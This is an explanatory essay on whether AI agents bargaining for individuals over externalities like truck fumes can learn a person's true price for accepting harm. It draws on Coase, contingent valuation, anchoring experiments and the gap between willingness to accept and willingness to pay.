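# Can an AI advocate learn a person's true reservation price for harms?

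## What would an AI advocate have to know before it accepts a harm on your behalf?

An AI advocate is an AI agent that bargains on behalf of one person, its principal. Some writers on AI and economics want such agents to settle disputes over externalities, which regulators and courts mostly handle now. An externality is a harm or benefit that one party's action brings to others who did not agree to it, such as exhaust fumes, late-night music or a new building that blocks the neighbours' light. The advocate would accept such a harm if the payment were high enough and refuse it otherwise. It would therefore have to know the lowest payment its principal would truly accept, which most people have never had a reason to work out.

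Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the example of a family whose child has asthma. The family's advocate posts a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street. When a delivery truck's agent plans its route, it compares the cost of paying a "clean air fee" to the family and their neighbours with the cost of a detour. If the fee is cheaper, the agent pays it and the truck comes through. Otherwise, the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, all the advocates on the street drop their price to zero or below, because the people they represent want her to get there fast.

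The fee in this story has to be a specific amount. Krier expects the advocate to work it out from many conversations, settings the user adjusts, and continuous learning as the user's life changes. He grants that its model of the person will never be perfect. Most of his examples of what the model would contain are conditions, such as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or sharing a car if that adds less than ten minutes to the commute. One example is a price, a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity at off-peak hours, but electricity already has a market. There is no market for diesel fumes outside a child's bedroom, and people rarely mention a dollar figure for them in conversation.

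### Coase's bargain

The idea that neighbours could trade over a nuisance goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) to asking only how to restrain the party that does the harm. He discusses an English lawsuit of 1879, in which a doctor had built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and could not listen to his patients' chests over the noise of the machinery. Stopping the machines would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner. The court sided with the doctor, but Coase argued that the ruling need not have decided whether the machines kept running. If they added more to the confectioner's income than the noise took from the doctor's, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise, leaving both better off. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have offered to pay him to stop the machines.

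Coase also gave a numerical example in which a farmer grows a crop that sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, so the land earns $2. A neighbour's cattle stray and destroy $3 of the crop, but the law makes the neighbour pay for the damage, so the farmer still clears $2. If the farmer left the land idle, the neighbour would save $3, so any payment between $2 and $3 for doing so would make both of them better off. Coase could calculate the farmer's lowest acceptable payment from the farm's accounts, but the parent of an asthmatic child has no such accounts to work from.

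Coase did not think that such deals happen easily. Somebody has to find the other party, announce terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that people keep to it. These transaction costs, as economists call them, prevent many bargains that would otherwise be worthwhile. Coase thought that government regulation might well do better than private dealing where smoke reaches a vast number of people. Krier proposes that AI agents could make each of these steps cheap enough for the deals to go ahead. Coase's list ends with "and so on", but it doesn't mention the work of finding out one's own terms, which his farmer knows from the start.

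Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, do count that work as a cost, and they argue that AI agents reduce it. They call it preference elicitation, which means finding out what somebody wants. Their main case is matching people to jobs. Some of the best matching procedures known to economists need every participant to rank a great many options, which hardly anyone will do by hand. An agent could produce the ranking after reading a paragraph about the person's tastes. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to notice preferences that the person never put into words, as when a home buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks.

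Shahidi and colleagues also describe two ways an agent can get a person's preferences wrong. The person may be unable to state them fully or consistently, and the agent may misread what the person does state. They expect more trouble where a preference has many parts. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things at once. Truck fumes seem closer to the buyer's problem, since the price could depend on the hour, the child's health that week, whether the windows are open and how many trucks have already gone by. Their argument is about cost, and much of it is a forecast. Even if asking a question costs almost nothing, the answer can be misleading.

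### The number the advocate needs

Economists have exact definitions for the quantities involved. A person's reservation price for a harm is the lowest payment at which they would rather accept it than refuse. Willingness to accept, or WTA, is the smallest payment that leaves a person no worse off after a loss. In symbols:

v(y + WTA, harm) = v(y, no harm)

Here y is the person's income, and v is how well off they are with a given income in a given situation. The right-hand side is for their usual income and no truck. The left-hand side is for the truck and their usual income plus the payment. WTA is the payment that makes the two sides equal. If WTA is $8, the person is better off with the truck and $9 than with no truck, but worse off with the truck and $7.

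Willingness to pay, or WTP, is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a loss. For the same truck:

v(y − WTP, no harm) = v(y, harm)

Whether an advocate needs to know a person's willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA) depends on who holds the right. If trucks can use a street for free, the person has to pay to keep them away. *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf 2016), a history of how economists came to value the environment, credits the resource economist Alan Randall with drawing this point from Coase's work on property rights. On this view, people with a right to clean air would be selling it, so the natural question is what they would accept, while people without the right would have to buy it. In Krier's example, the truck pays the family, so the family holds the right and the advocate needs to know their WTA. Krier regards the starting allocation of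 rights as a constitutional choice that agents cannot make for a society.

The reservation price is also different from the asking price. An advocate may ask for $15 and settle for $10, but it should walk away from any offer below the reservation price. Every scheme for automated bargaining needs such a floor, including Krier's plan for neighbours to pool their minimum prices into a single offer.

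### What a wrong price costs

Suppose a person's true reservation price for one truck coming is $8. An advocate that reports $5 will accept an offer of $6, leaving the person $2 worse off than if the truck had never come. An advocate that reports $12 will refuse an offer of $10, and the person will miss out on a $2 gain.

The advocate's error causes a loss only when the offer falls between the true price and the advocate's estimate, and the loss is the difference between the offer and the true price. If the true price is $8 and the estimate is $5, the advocate rightly refuses $4 from the truck and rightly accepts $9. A rough estimate might therefore be good enough if most offers are far from it and the other side can't find out what it is. A truck's agent that learns the estimate is $5 will offer $5, and the principal will lose $3 every time.

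Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. An advocate that asks too little one day and too much the next may be right on average, yet its principal can lose on both days, first through a bad deal and then through a missed one. Small losses also add up over the million tiny transactions that Krier imagines running in the background. Losing $2 on each of ten trucks a day comes to $5,000 over a year of 250 working days. The principal might not notice, because her bank statement would list the fees as income without showing that they were too small.

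### Three meanings of "true price"

The $8 above was the true price by stipulation. Outside an example, "true price" can mean three things, and the same truck can have a different price under each. It can mean what the person would accept in a real exchange today, such as the $5 a parent in a hurry accepts on her phone. It can mean what she would accept with good information and time to think, which might be $8 after a talk with her son's doctor. Or it can mean the payment that would leave the family no worse off, counting the bad nights and missed school, which might be $11 even if nobody in the family ever works it out.

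The definitions already contain this ambiguity. A reservation price concerns what a person would rather do, while WTA concerns how well off they are. The two agree only when people choose what is good for them. The symbol v can stand for the person's judgement in the moment, their considered judgement, or how things actually turn out. For Coase's farmer, all of these come to $2 if he does the arithmetic correctly.

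Krier asks whether agents should "debias" negotiations or faithfully represent people's psychological quirks, and he leaves the question open. An advocate that represents the quirks seeks the price its principal would accept today, which may shift with the last number she saw (psychologists call this anchoring). An advocate that corrects them needs some other standard. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, leans towards reflection. He argues that when an agent fails to infer what someone wants, it is often because the person's preferences are imprecise or still changing, and that the agent may be more useful in helping them discover what they want.

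The parent's considered price is an appealing target, but the advocate would choose which facts she sees and in what order, so it would help produce the answer it then records. Aiming for the payment that leaves the family no worse off avoids that problem, but the advocate could then overrule a parent who knows her own mind. Each target also requires different evidence. Watching her sell shows what she would take today. Finding her considered price requires informing her and asking again, and finding out whether $11 made up for the fumes requires following how the family fares afterwards. Rothschild adds that misalignment between agent and person matters more when the agent completes a transaction than when it only presents options. An advocate completes transactions when it takes fees in a split second while its principal is at work.

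### The dispute over asking people

Economists have been trying to price things like this for some sixty years, largely by survey. In a method called contingent valuation, a survey describes a change, such as cleaner air or an oil spill, and asks people what they would pay or accept for it. The answer is a stated preference, a value inferred from what people say they would choose or pay rather than from what they did. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, point out that a survey can in principle cover goods, and terms for providing them, that nobody has yet observed. According to Banzhaf, the method was first applied by Robert Davis, a Harvard doctoral student who interviewed visitors to the Maine woods in the early 1960s. Davis asked whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, then raised the amount after a yes or lowered it after a no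 until their answer changed. An AI advocate could question its principal in much the same way.

Large sums came to depend on the method after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, recounts what followed. The state of Alaska paid for a survey, which Carson helped to run, that put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid another such spill at about $3 billion. A separate estimate put the value of the recreation days lost in Prince William Sound at $4 million. Nearly all of the difference was the value that people placed on the area without ever visiting it. The survey measured WTP, although Carson notes that WTA is the theoretically correct measure for harm from a spill. Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, then held a conference of research it had sponsored, which concluded overall that contingent valuation is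 unreliable. The US government convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which in 1993 cautiously supported the method and set rules for using it. In 1994 the two camps debated the method in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that survey answers must at least be consistent with one another when there is no market to check them against, and that the surveys had failed such tests. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, described how researchers had made the surveys more reliable, for instance by asking people to vote yes or no on a tax for a stated purpose, and replied to the charge that the results contradict economic theory.

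Both sides had interests in the outcome. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* reports that Diamond, Hausman and several other critics testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson discloses that he led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the spill.

The same journal returned to the question in 2012. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) wrote that he had been dubious about the method twenty years before and now thought it hopeless. He named three lasting problems: people overstate values when no money is at stake (hypothetical bias), their WTP and WTA lie far apart, and they give similar figures for goods of very different extent (the embedding or scope problem). He thought the last problem was the hardest to cure, and attributed it to many respondents having no stable preference to report and "inventing their answers on the fly". Hausman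 concluded that such studies should have "zero weight in public decision-making". Carson replied that much of this is also true of ordinary buying and selling, and that careful surveys do better than careless ones. Across 83 studies that allowed a comparison, he and his colleagues had found that survey values averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour. He also warned that the alternative to a survey is often to count the loss as zero. A year later, in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), other economists disputed Hausman's claims, without claiming that the debate had been settled in the method's favour.

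These arguments were about averages over large samples of strangers, most of whom answered once. An advocate has one person to learn about, can ask her the same question again next month, and can see what she does when the money is real. That should help with hypothetical bias. It helps much less if Hausman is right that people improvise their answers, because she might then have no settled price for the advocate to find, even by averaging her replies to a thousand questions.

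## Do people have a fixed price for a harm before they are asked?

In textbook economics, a person's income and tastes determine her price for a harm, and asking her only reveals it. Many psychologists think instead that people have few such prices in advance. When asked for one, they put it together from whatever comes to mind, including the wording of the question and any numbers they have just seen. Psychologists call the results constructed preferences. Hausman's charge that survey respondents invent their answers is a harsh version of this view.

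If he is right, an AI advocate's own first question could set the price that all its later questions seem to confirm.

### Putting a price on a noise

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people named a price for enduring something unpleasant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used an annoying noise because such noises have no market price and people could hear a sample before pricing it.

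In the main version, 132 people at MIT, mostly students, heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked a second group the same question with 50 cents, and didn't ask a third group. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would take to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, going through the three lengths three times. After each answer, a computer drew a random price between 5 cents and a dollar. If the draw was above the person's price, they heard the noise and earned the amount drawn. If it was below, they got neither. People do best under this rule by stating their real minimum, and the experimenters explained that to everyone.

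People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average to sit through a noise. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who had seen no figure asked for 44. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although everyone kept seeing prices from the same distribution. The 50-cent group sat through fewer noises than the 10-cent group (2.8 versus 4.5) and earned less money ($1.53 versus $2.16).

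Yet people also asked for more when the harm lasted longer, on average 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The ratios between these prices were about the same whichever figure people had started from, so one group's answers alone would suggest that its members had settled prices in mind. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. People raise their price in an orderly way as the harm gets longer, but an arbitrary first figure helps to set the overall level.

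The students might have taken the 10 or 50 cents as a hint about what the noise was worth, or they might not have cared about such small amounts. So in the next version, the noises were ten times as long and the payments ten times as large. Each of the 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security number into a starting figure, so that 678 became $6.78. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76.

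Half of these students priced the shortest noise first and half priced the longest first. Their average prices were:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Each row makes sense by itself. But the group that started with 100 seconds first gave a price of $3.78, and the group that started with 600 seconds gave $5.16, a small difference for a noise six times as long. Each group then moved up or down from its first answer, and the groups ended up nearly two dollars apart on the same noises. An advocate that asks about one truck and then ten could record different prices from an advocate that starts with ten.

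Bidding against other people did not remove the influence of the first price either. In another version of the experiment, 53 students bid in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders in each auction heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. For a minute of noise, students who had first considered 10 cents bid 67 cents on average, while those who had first considered a dollar bid $2.11. Bids within each group converged over successive rounds, but the groups did not converge with one another. If neighbours' advocates watch each other's prices, they could also settle on a common price that nobody has worked out.

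In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each paired with a hypothetical offer. One group considered offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered them in reverse order. For the third noise, the first group asked for 45 cents after considering 90, while the second asked for 63 cents after considering 10. The first offer influenced their prices more than the latest one, which is a problem for an advocate that learns by making a series of offers.

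After the pricing in the social security version, students ranked the noise in a list of everyday annoyances, and their starting figure made no detectable difference to where they ranked it. On average they put it just below missing a bus by a few seconds and just above finding that the milk had gone off. The parent of the asthmatic child may likewise know that she minds a truck more than a barking dog, and still have little idea how many dollars either is worth. A starting figure can also affect answers that aren't given in money. When 59 people in Berkeley had to choose between the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162.

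*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. An advocate negotiating over a neighbour's band practice, for example, might be unable to determine whether its principal should receive money for listening or pay to listen.

### When choices and prices disagree

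The form of the question can also change the answer. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. A common explanation is that people focus more on the dollar prize when they have to answer in dollars, and more on the odds when they choose between bets.

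Suppose the parent would choose one truck a week at night over one every afternoon, but names a higher price for accepting the night truck. If both trucks offer the same fee and only one can come, an advocate will admit the night truck if it has learned from her choices, but the afternoon truck if it has learned from her prices.

Rankings can also flip when people judge options one at a time. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsee and others about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw both candidates preferred the second, but people who saw only one rated the first more favourably, presumably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. "Forty trucks a month" may be just as hard to judge until the parent hears how many use the next street.

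One theory of why this happens is that a dollar answer mostly expresses an attitude. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested this theory on 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum. The visitors read short headlines about public problems, 37 in all, such as pollution that threatened reptiles on the Mexican coast. Some visitors said how much they would voluntarily contribute to a proposed remedy. Others instead rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the importance of the problem.

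The dollar answers put the problems in much the same order as the ratings did. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, average contributions and average support for government action had a correlation of 0.84. When Kahneman and Ritov drew new samples from the dollar answers and ranked the problems again, the orders correlated at 0.87, only slightly higher than the correlation with the support ratings. The importance ratings correlated with the dollar answers at 0.76, even though the people who gave those ratings had not read about any remedy.

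Kahneman and Ritov conclude that these people were reporting how strongly they felt, on a dollar scale that may well be arbitrary. Such an attitude is a reaction to one thing considered alone, so it need not match the person's choice between two things or grow with the size of the problem. The correlations alone don't prove this, because people with real values for these causes would also offer more money for the ones they thought important. But real values are harder to reconcile with the narrow spread of the dollar answers. With extreme answers capped at $100, the average contribution ranged from $2.24 to protect Spanish moss to about $24 to stop the burning of the South American rain forest. It seems unlikely that people value the forest only about ten times as much as the moss.

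The parent's case differs from that of the museum visitors, who were considering gifts to distant causes. No money changed hands, and the correlations concern group averages. The parent will breathe the fumes herself, and Kahneman and Ritov accept that when people price something they will use themselves, a survey presumably has the ordinary strengths and weaknesses of market research. But if she is angry at the delivery company, her price may include that anger, and an advocate would have trouble separating it from the rest of the price.

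### Practice and discovery

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott offered a more hopeful account, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are rough and impulsive, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices settle on what they wanted all along. If he is right, many of the odd results come from testing people who are new to the task.

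Some evidence suggests that people's prices become more stable with experience. James Cox and David Grether reported that preference reversals faded when people priced bets in repeated auctions with real money. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2024) found that an arbitrary figure had more influence on the wage people demanded for a task if they had less education and less experience of the labour market. Ariely and colleagues point out, however, that the bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids to the market price. Their bids may have become consistent because they were copying each other.

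Both accounts predict that people's answers will settle down with practice. If people are discovering a price they already have, those who started from different figures should end up at the same one, whereas if they are constructing a price, each should stay near their own starting figure. The noise experiments tested this directly, and the groups' answers did not converge. This is evidence that people construct their prices, though nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice.

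The noise was also easy to learn about, since people knew exactly what a minute of it was like. Fumes are harder to learn about because, after a bad night, the parent can't easily tell whether the truck, the pollen or a cold caused it. She could sell access to her street for years without getting the feedback that Plott's account requires.

### Do the anchoring results hold up?

Researchers have disputed how much arbitrary starting figures, or anchors, move prices. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the main noise experiment as closely as they could with 116 students in Bologna. Students who first considered 50 euro cents asked for 25 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 asked for 20. The difference was 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original, and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). The researchers in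 both experiments counted any answer above 100 cents as 101. Without that adjustment, the difference in Bologna disappeared.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in a post on the blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the Bologna results were entirely consistent with the original ones. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, since only 76 of its students saw either figure. Its margin of error ran from a 4-cent difference in the wrong direction to a 15-cent difference in the expected one. The original 20-cent difference lies outside that range but also has a wide margin of error, and the original data no longer exist. The Bologna students also responded less to the length of the noise, so relative to length, the anchor mattered about as much as it had at MIT. Maniadis and colleagues themselves concluded from this and other experiments that anchors affect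 prices, but that nobody yet knows by how much.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, reproduces an account of an experiment by Tufano in which an anchor had no effect on the payment people wanted for drinking a bad-tasting liquid. For ordinary products, the original result came from 55 business students, who first considered paying a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. The fifth with the highest numbers were then willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried something similar in 2012 with computer-generated numbers, people with high numbers offered slightly less than people with low ones.

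Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the results differ. In their first study, the people with the highest numbers offered 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those with the lowest, depending on the product, an effect between the two earlier results. Neither the source of the number (a social security card or a shuffled deck) nor the setting in which the students took part (a class or a laboratory) made a clear difference. When Yoon and colleagues pooled their data with earlier studies, anchors had more effect if the low and high figures covered more of the range that people would plausibly pay. For example, someone who would never pay more than $20 will probably respond to $50 much as she responds to $25.

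*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on many kinds of numerical judgment, including prices. It finds a large anchoring effect overall, even after allowing for studies that went unpublished because they found nothing. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, and shrinks when people have an incentive to answer well. Brzozowicz (2020), in *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, similarly found that only one of several anchors changed what people would pay for a cosmetic product, and that anchor was the real price of a similar product.

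So the most surprising claim, that digits from a social security card can set a price, has the weakest support. This is only slightly reassuring, because an advocate has no reason to show its principal random digits. If it asks the parent whether she would take $6 for a truck, she may assume that $6 is the usual payment, and figures that seem informative move prices most reliably. Yet the going rate on other streets is very little evidence of what the fumes do to her son.

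### No settled answer between $5 and $20

Even Ariely and colleagues think there are limits to the prices people will accept. They suggest that a buyer starts with a range. A shopper might be sure to buy an ordinary bottle of wine below $5 and sure to refuse it above $30. At $25 she has no clear preference, but she still has to say yes or no. If she says yes, she treats that answer as a precedent and later prices a better bottle above $25.

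The parent may be in the same position with trucks. She rejects $5, accepts $20 and has no settled answer in between. Economists call such preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

A small extra payment can distinguish indifference from being unable to decide. If the parent were indifferent between no truck and a truck with $12, an extra dollar would make her prefer the truck. If she still can't decide at $13, she wasn't indifferent at $12. Being unable to decide need not make her irrational. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the standard theory of choice works without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options.

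One way to describe her position is in terms of her willingness to accept (WTA). Suppose she has two ways of weighing the truck. When she thinks about lost sleep, her WTA is $5. When she thinks about the risk of an asthma attack, it is $20. Her preferences then settle the matter only where both ways of weighing agree:

offer ≤ lowest WTA ($5): refuse

offer ≥ highest WTA ($20): accept

If she accepts $12, she gains $7 on the first weighing and loses $8 on the second. Unless she has a reason to prefer one weighing, she has no single true price to compare the offer with.

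An advocate may have only a range for a parent's price because her preferences are incomplete or because it hasn't asked her enough questions. If she has a firm price of $9 and the advocate has asked her only about $5 and $20, it knows only that her price is between those figures. Further questions would narrow the range to $9, whatever their order. If her preferences are incomplete, further questions may also narrow the range, but only by pushing her to make up her mind, and the price she settles on could depend on which question came first. An advocate should therefore record whether she said she couldn't decide, and whether her answer to the same offer changed after she saw a different figure. Neither sign is conclusive, since people also change their answers when they are tired or not paying attention.

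### What to store, and what a single number does in bargaining

For the parent with incomplete preferences, the advocate should store both ends of her range and the figures she had seen before she answered. It also needs her instructions for offers within that range.

Suppose instead that the advocate stores one number, and that the truck's detour would cost $15. If the advocate's first question mentioned a low figure, it might have stored $7, and it will let the truck in for any fee of $7 or more. If the question mentioned a high figure, it might have stored $18, and the truck will take the detour because that is cheaper. Whether the family breathes fumes then depends on the figure in the first question. A delivery company would have good reason to show families a low figure before their advocates ask them anything. Ariely and colleagues warn that arbitrary prices in an economy can come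 from "historical accident or deliberate manipulation".

An advocate that relies on a single price can also lose money when that price shifts. Suppose it sells a right of entry for $7 on Monday. On Tuesday the parent reads about asthma, the stored price rises to $18, and the advocate pays $12 to cancel the right. The family is back where it started, but $5 poorer. An advocate that acts only when an offer is clearly better would have sold the right for no less than $20 and paid no more than $5 to cancel it, so it could not lose money by selling the right and then canceling it.

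But an advocate that refuses everything below $20 has, in practice, a reservation price of $20, so it will never make a deal when the detour costs $15. Asking the parent each time would avoid this, but she can't answer in the split second available as a truck passes. She could instead set a rule in advance, such as accepting $12 on school days when her son is out. Her rule would still be a constructed preference, but she would have constructed it deliberately, knowing its purpose, and she could change it later.

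The range matters even more when neighbours pool their minimum prices, as Krier proposes. If ten families each have a range from $5 to $20, their combined minimum is between $50 and $200. Suppose a company offers them a total of $100 to allow a night delivery. If each family's AI advocate had stored a single number, the advocates would add the numbers up and answer yes or no, even though no family had decided whether it would accept an equal share of $10. If the advocates had stored ranges instead, they would find that the offer falls within the combined range and would have to ask the families.

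## Why do people ask more to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it?

An advocate could ask the parent how much she would want for letting the truck in, and how much she would pay to keep it out. Her answers would probably be far apart. In a 1974 survey, duck hunters said they would pay $247 on average to save a marsh but would want $1,044 to accept its loss, so their willingness to accept (WTA) was about four times their willingness to pay (WTP). Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, has serious doubts about whether such early surveys measured economic values at all, but notes that later experiments with real goods and cash produced the same pattern.

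If the whole gap reflects what the parent wants, her advocate should use the higher figure when she is being paid to accept the harm and the lower one when she is paying to avoid it. But if part of the gap is a mistake, an advocate that repeats the mistake will cost her money.

### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell gathered 201 experiments from 45 studies in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999; journal version 2002). The goods ranged from chocolates and hunting licences to nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with bacteria. For each experiment, they divided the average willingness to accept (WTA) by the average willingness to pay (WTP). The mean ratio was 7.17, but the median was 2.60, because a few enormous ratios pull the mean up. They left out the largest ratio, 2,858, which came from a study of salmonella.

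| Type of good | Mean ratio of WTA to WTP | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 25 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 2.0 | 39 |

The gap between what people ask and what they would pay is larger for goods that are less like things sold in a shop. Diesel fumes outside a child's bedroom affect health and have no market, so they belong near the top of the table. But ratios also vary a lot within each group. The mean ratio was 4.0 for tasting a bitter but harmless liquid, which is closer to the noise experiments than to saving a marsh.

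The gap doesn't seem to come from careless surveys. Horowitz and McConnell found that it did not differ significantly between experiments with real and hypothetical payments. Procedures that reward truthful answers gave larger gaps, and students gave smaller gaps than the general public. Some studies dropped people who refused any payment, which makes the average willingness to accept (WTA) too low.

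Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found an overall WTA/WTP ratio of 3.28, and 6.23 for environmental goods. They used the logarithm of each ratio, which gives extreme values less weight and probably explains some of the drop from 7.17. They agree that weak methods cannot explain the whole gap, but in their data, procedures that reward truthful answers do shrink it. The gap was also smaller among people with experience of valuing the good. It was smaller in more recent studies too, which changes in study design only partly explain.

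### When money can't replace what was lost

For a long time economists expected almost no gap. In standard theory, the two prices differ because a person who pays ends up poorer and a person who receives payment ends up richer, and richer people can afford to value things more. Robert Willig showed in 1976 how small this effect usually is for changes in price, and Alan Randall and John Stoll extended the result to changes in quantity. As a rule of thumb:

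WTA − WTP ≈ e × V² / y

Here V is roughly what the change is worth, y is income, and e is how quickly that value rises with income (e is 1 if someone 10 per cent richer values the change 10 per cent more). If e is 1, a person with an income of $50,000 who faces a harm worth $100 would ask only 20 cents more to accept it than they would pay to avoid it. Knetsch quotes a 1987 textbook by Randall that calls the difference "trivial" for many goods.

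In 1991 Hanemann, who later defended surveys in the 1994 debate, showed that the same theory allows a large gap when money is a poor substitute for the thing lost. Suppose a person's wellbeing is her money multiplied by her quiet:

u = money × quiet

She has 100 in money and 10 units of quiet, so u is 1,000. A building site would cut her quiet to 5. If she has a right to quiet, the payment must bring her back to 1,000:

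(100 + WTA) × 5 = 1,000, so WTA = 100

If the builder has the right to make noise, she starts from 100 × 5 = 500, and the most she would pay for her quiet is the amount that leaves her there:

(100 − WTP) × 10 = 500, so WTP = 50

If the noise cut her quiet to 1 instead, her WTA would be 900 and her WTP would be 90. As quiet approaches zero, her WTA grows without limit, but her WTP only approaches 100 because she can't pay more than she has.

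Now take a neighbour for whom money and quiet are perfect substitutes, with u = money + 10 × quiet. Each unit of quiet he loses is worth exactly 10 to him, whatever else he has:

| Quiet falls from 10 to | Her WTA | Her WTP | His WTA | His WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The two neighbours would pay the same amounts to avoid the noise, but she needs ten times as much as he does to accept the worst noise. Neither is making a mistake, and an advocate that asked only what they would pay could not detect this difference.

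For the smallest loss, her two prices are almost equal, so standard theory predicts hardly any gap for one truck among thousands, even if nothing can replace clean air. But suppose her advocate sold off her quiet in ninety sales of 0.1 each, always at 1.01, the right price for the first sale. It would collect about 91, when she would need 900 to make up for the total loss. An advocate that handles many tiny transactions has to raise its price as quiet runs out, or it will sell the last of it for far too little.

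### Would people really spend the extra money that way?

Hanemann's explanation is hard to test directly because nobody has good measurements of how well money substitutes for a marsh or a night's sleep. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, Horowitz and McConnell (2000) tested it indirectly, using a result from the economist Robert Sugden.

Suppose the woman in the example accepts 100 and her quiet falls to 5. She now has 200 in money. If someone offered to sell the quiet back, she would pay exactly 100, because that returns her to where she began. When she had only 100 in money, she would have paid 50. An extra 100 in money has therefore raised her WTP by 50, or half of the extra money. More generally:

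share of extra income she would give for the good ≈ 1 − WTP/WTA

For ordinary goods such as mugs, people typically ask three times as much to give the good up as they would pay to get it. That ratio implies that they would be willing to spend about two thirds of any extra income on the good. Horowitz and McConnell point out that someone who won $100 in a lottery would then be willing to spend $67 of it on mugs. The average ratio for health and safety implies that people would be willing to spend 90 cents of every extra dollar on them.

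People's answers vary much less with income than the ratios of asking price to willingness to pay imply. In a 1987 study of a public good by David Brookshire and Don Coursey, the ratios implied that people would give between 59 and 99 cents of each extra dollar for it. Comparing richer and poorer people in the same study gave a figure of about 0.3 cents. Horowitz and McConnell conclude that a lack of close substitutes cannot explain gaps as large as those in the experiments.

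A gap of this kind could still be large in a particular case. A parent might well give up 90 cents of every extra dollar to keep her son from permanently losing his health, but she would hardly do so to stop a single truck. If she wants $20 to let one truck in but would pay only $5 to keep it out, most of the difference must come from something else.

Horowitz and McConnell leave open the cause of this gap. People's answers about what they would pay or accept may not match their real preferences, perhaps especially when they are asked about accepting money. Or their answers may be accurate, and the standard theory may be wrong about what they prefer.

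### Giving something up

The best-known psychological explanation is loss aversion, the idea that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A person who owns a good sees selling it as a loss, so she asks for more than she would have paid to get it. Economists call this difference the endowment effect.

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published the classic experiments in 1990. They gave coffee mugs to half the students in a group at Cornell University and let the others make offers for them. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, the university shop sold the same mugs for $6. The owners would not sell for less than $5.25 on average, while the others would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The researchers had handed out the mugs at random, so about half should have changed hands, but far fewer did.

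*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites another experiment by Kahneman and his colleagues, in which the median seller wanted $7.12 for a mug and the median buyer offered $2.87. The experiment also had a group of choosers, who didn't own a mug but could take either a mug or a sum of money. Like the sellers, the choosers would go home with either a mug or cash, so the standard theory predicts the same price for both groups. The median chooser valued the mug at $3.12.

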